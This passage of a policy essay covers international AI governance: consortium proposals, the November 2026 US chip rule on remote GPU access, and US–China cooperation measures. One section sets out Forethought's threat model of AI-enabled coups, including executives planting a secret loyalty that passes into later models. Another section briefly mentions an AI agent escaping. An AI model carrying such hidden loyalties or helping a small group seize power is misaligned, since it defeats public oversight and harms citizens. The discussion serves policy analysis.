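*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states run one secure laboratory together and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. The United States offered something similar for atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. China would probably see a laboratory open only to American allies as a larger American project. If China joined, each side would know more about the other's capabilities,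 but might suspect it of using the results in a secret programme at home.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Concentrating AI also creates a danger inside the country that has it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few officials or executives, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Rising costs or a government-led merger of AI projects might first leave only one leading project. Once AI could do AI research, that project might pull far ahead of the others. Its leaders could then keep the best model to themselves, citing security.

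They could use AI to design weapons without employing staff who might expose the plan, or to hack the army's robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Forethought, a research organisation, also fears that a company head could order AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later models until an army bought one.

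The security reasons for restricting access to AI could be genuine. If only 20 people may use a model, terrorists will struggle to get hold of it, but nobody else can check what those 20 people do with it. Forethought therefore advises governments to centralise AI only when necessary to reduce other risks. It also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup.

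Forethought also recommends letting several independent bodies use a model while guarding its files closely, even against the company's own executives. A parliament, a court's technical staff and a rival firm could all use the same model through a monitored service, without holding a copy that a terrorist could steal. This would remove much of the conflict between preventing coups and preventing terrorism. It would reassure a foreign rival less, because the rival would still need the owner's permission to use the model.

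The argument assumes AI far more capable than that of 2025, and the routes that rely on loyal machines also require armies or ministries to depend on those machines. It also counts against concentrated control of AI in general, not only control by governments, since Forethought lists the leaders of AI companies among the most likely plotters.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Export controls on advanced chips can limit both rogue groups and rival states. Countries mostly worked together on older controls for goods with military uses. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement keep lists of restricted goods that all their members accept. But the United States acted alone in October 2022, when it began restricting chip sales to China to slow the country's development of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research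 institute, attributes the restrictions to concern about Chinese military and surveillance systems.

Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, reportedly used around 2,300 advanced chips remotely. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule's terms in its guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

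- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
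- Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

The rule also formally removed an export classification for AI model files. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government's Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way to stop foreign customers from getting around existing restrictions. The announcement does not mention criminals or terrorists. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, likewise describes the ban on selling China the best chips as an attempt to keep an edge over a rival.

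The threshold of 760 H100 chips is also far too high to affect a gang directly. A model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up about 375 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. It would fit on five or six H100s, so 760 could run more than 100 copies. A rogue group that has already downloaded a model could use it without coming near the threshold.

### How the rule could slow rogue groups anyway

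The rule could still delay rogue groups, because some of the best models they can download come from the Chinese companies it affects. One of these companies, Moonshot, makes the leading open-weight model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with two of the companies, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

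The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the US government and American competitors. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new US chip rule could push the release into 2027. Part of the delay came from OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Private firms can therefore slow a rival country's AI without an order from their own government.

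Suppose each new open-weight model matches the best commercial models of three months earlier. If one is released every six months, a gang waits an average of six months for a new ability, because the three-month lag is followed by an average of three months until the next release. With one release a year, the average wait is nine months, which would give hospitals and software companies three more months to prepare.

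The real gain could be smaller, because other developers, including American ones, release models at other times. Scarcity also encourages developers to do more with fewer chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said it matched models with two to three trillion. At half a byte per parameter, it would take about 19 H100s just to hold a model with three trillion. If Z.AI is right, its response to scarcity has produced a model that a small group could run more easily.

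### The cost to relations with China

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule on 17 November, before it took effect. The ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and stretching the idea of national security, and promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has ways to retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.

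Despite the dispute, President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quoted Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy. He attributed this to China's effort to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

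Bessent argues that pressure helps cooperation. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss limits only because America was ahead. That may be partly true, since the side that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader. But it also has reason to distrust limits that would keep it behind, and chip controls add to its fear of falling further behind, even if the officials who write them only want to keep AI from terrorists.

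Policy changes make American motives harder to read. The United States reopened sales of H200 chips to China in January 2026, while Congress was considering limits on renting chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called these mixed signals. A government that loosens its controls for a trade deal will struggle to persuade a rival that they are about safety.

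### Non-proliferation that a rival could accept

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue for keeping AI from terrorists on the grounds that rival states share an interest in doing so. Because terrorists are less predictable than governments, the paper proposes limiting what they can do by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files and making AI services screen their customers.

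They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union after 1991. The United States helped an old enemy protect its uranium because both countries would have suffered if terrorists had got hold of it. They likewise want the United States to encourage China to keep track of its own AI chips. The November rule, by contrast, tries to keep AI chips away from Chinese companies.

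Their plan sometimes blurs this distinction. Their example of smuggling is a site in Singapore that secretly sends its chips on to China, which would strengthen a rival state but not a terrorist group. Chips are also less like uranium than the plan implies, because a bomb-maker needs uranium for every bomb, while a group with a finished model needs few chips to run it. Model files are more like dangerous material, because whoever gets them can copy them endlessly.

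Guarding the files of AI models need not alarm a rival state very much. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not a superpower's spies. Security against those spies could take years to build, and they think pursuing it would increase the risk of sabotage. They consider publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction potentially far more dangerous than having a rival state steal it. They suggest an international ban on releasing the files of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

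Keeping AI models from rogue groups while tolerating theft by rival states is the most promising way to reduce both rogue use and rivalry between states. But a state that steals a model may guard it badly or pass it to a proxy, and a rogue group could then get it. A government with a large lead in AI would also find it hard to tolerate theft just to reassure a rival.

### Rules for others and rules for governments themselves

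Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China, but he sees some room for cooperation on biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism. The US and Chinese governments have begun to act on a similar idea. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that after the summit in May 2026, Bessent announced a protocol to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments. Semafor found that some American politicians were open to talks if they could see the details, while others worried that a dialogue could backfire.

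In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Plans for the November dialogue also included sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures could help if an AI agent escaped or a gang attacked both countries, but they do not limit what either government does with its own AI.

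Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would make military systems recognisable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks that others could verify, rather than limit AI itself. Companies would join to win better-paid government contracts, get help with compliance costs and keep access to large markets. If the cartel worked, a rival could tell a hospital's AI from an army's, which would ease the security dilemma. It would do little about hacking and covert propaganda, because a unit that wants to hide its work would not label its software.

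Broader efforts to manage AI risks are vaguer. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

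| Measure | Limits on governments' own use | Limits on others |
|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi agreement, as Bessent describes it | People must take part in major military decisions | None |
| US–China protocol on non-state actors | None announced | Would keep the strongest models from them |
| US–China incident channel | None | None |
| US chip rule | None on the United States | Exporters need licences; Chinese companies lose computing power |
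| Ban on releasing expert virology models (proposal) | Governments could keep such models | Nobody could publish them |
| AI cartel (proposal) | Members would have to mark military AI but could still use it | Companies that refuse could lose customers |
| Paris Call | No limit on military use, spying or propaganda | Companies promise some testing and alerts |
| UN framework (not yet written) | Undecided | Undecided |

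Only the agreement between Trump and Xi directly restricts how governments use AI in war, and it leaves much unspecified. Bessent spoke of "major" military action without defining the term. An army that strikes 1,000 targets a day could comply by having an officer approve each one within seconds.

Governments have long found it easier to restrict others than themselves. In 2004 the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members kept their own nuclear weapons, voted unanimously for Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does bind states, but the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspectors would find it even harder to detect a broken promise about AI, because an army that had agreed to require human approval for an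 AI system's actions could remove that step with a software update.
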